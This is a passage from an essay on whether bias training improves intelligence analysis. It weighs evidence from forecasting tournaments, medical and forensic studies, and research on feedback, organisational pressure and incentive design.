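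Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 11% lower than untrained ones (lower is better). If untrained forecasters averaged 0.20, trained ones would average about 0.178 to 0.188. For a single forecast, a 10% improvement is roughly the difference between giving 60% and 62% to an event that then happens. The gain was small, but it came from an hour of training and appeared consistently over the four years.

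Among the alternatives to games, the forecasting tournament provides the most useful evidence for an intelligence agency. Real events determined the correct answers, so participants could not improve by guessing what the researchers hoped to see. Someone who merely became more cautious, or who overcorrected for a bias, would have made worse forecasts on many questions and lost points. The tournament also covered many events that occurred and many that did not, while the Paris study relied on a single car race.

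The study does not show that confirmation bias fell, because a better score could have come entirely from paying attention to how often similar events happen. The forecasters were also volunteers who knew they would be scored. Their questions had clear answers and deadlines, while an analyst's explanation of why a general moved his troops may never be scored.

### Doctors and forensic examiners

Trials in medicine suggest that the content of the training matters more than whether it mentions bias. In a controlled trial with 191 participants, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) taught senior medical students "cognitive forcing strategies", which are deliberate checks such as looking for a second problem after finding the first. The trained students made no fewer diagnostic errors on test cases than the others.

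Mamede and colleagues (2020) taught doctors about diseases instead. They randomly assigned medical residents in Brazil to practise on cases of either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea, in which they compared the possible diagnoses and received feedback. A week later, they exposed the residents to a particular disease, then gave them cases that resembled it but had another cause. Doctors tend to choose a diagnosis that comes easily to mind, but residents who had practised on the relevant complaint less often mistook these cases for the disease they had recently seen.

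The two trials involved people at different stages of training, so they do not directly compare the methods. But diagnosticity could explain the second result. Someone who knows which symptoms separate two diseases can check her first impression against them, whereas a student who remembers to look for an alternative diagnosis may not recognise it. An agency could likewise teach its analysts what armies do before an attack but rarely do before an exercise.

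Forensic laboratories can sometimes remove the cause of the bias. Dror and colleagues (2015) recommend that an examiner analyse a trace from a crime scene and record her findings before she sees the suspect's sample, so that she cannot bend her reading of a smudged fingerprint to fit the suspect. An intelligence agency could similarly ask a second analyst to interpret satellite images before reading the first analyst's draft. It could not use this approach everywhere, because an analyst may be unable to understand a report without the context that biases her.

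### Feedback, recognition and pressure

Much of an analyst's work never produces the feedback that improved the residents' diagnoses. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, give several reasons why political judgements are hard to score. If an expert said in 1988 that the Soviet Union would collapse within ten years but not within five, it is unclear whether to mark her wrong or to praise her for coming closer than nearly everyone else. If she forecast the effects of a policy that the government then rejected, nobody can check her forecast. An analyst who overestimated an enemy can say that underestimating it would have been a worse mistake. Even when people do get feedback, according to Aczel and colleagues, they tend to take credit for successes and find other explanations for failures.

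Analysts also have to notice when a lesson applies. Morewedge and colleagues cite a study in which philosophers trained in logic were as inconsistent about similar moral dilemmas as academics without that training. The philosophers presumably knew the relevant principles but did not see that they applied to the dilemmas. A required form has an advantage here because the analyst has to fill it in whether or not she remembers her training.

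Organisational pressure is harder to deal with because training individuals does not change it. Tetlock and Mellers warn that analysts who depend too heavily on politicians' approval may become afraid to report anything unwelcome. An analyst in that position might consider several explanations carefully and still report the one her superiors expect. In the Iraq case, some of the doubts about Curveball inside the agencies never reached the people who needed to know about them.

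Agencies can try to reduce bias by rewarding either good process or accurate forecasts, but both approaches have risks. US standards issued in 2007 mostly concern process, such as whether a report explains its sources and considers alternatives where appropriate. Tetlock and Mellers note that process rules can turn into ritual. An analyst who has already reached a conclusion can fill in an Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) matrix to match it. Rewarding accuracy avoids that problem but gives people a reason to manipulate their scores. When the food company H. J. Heinz paid managers bonuses for increasing earnings, they adjusted the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. Analysts could similarly improve their scores by volunteering for easy forecasts.

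Rewards can also change which mistakes people make without improving their judgement. In an example from Tetlock and Mellers, three analysts are equally good at telling countries that are building nuclear weapons from those that are not, but they require different amounts of evidence before raising the alarm. If an agency punishes missed threats more than false alarms, all three will raise the alarm on less evidence, so they will catch more weapons programmes but also accuse more innocent countries. The doctors who played *Night Shift* changed mainly in this way, and an agency that counted only the threats its analysts caught would mistake such a change for better analysis.

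These limits strengthen the case for changing procedures and rewards. But someone has to design a procedure before analysts can use it, and analysts also make judgements that no procedure covers, such as when a minister telephones with an unexpected question or a source says something odd during an interview. A trained habit could help in those cases. The best evidence for this comes from the forecasting tournaments, where an hour of training improved answers to questions on many unrelated subjects. The Paris experiment provides weaker support.
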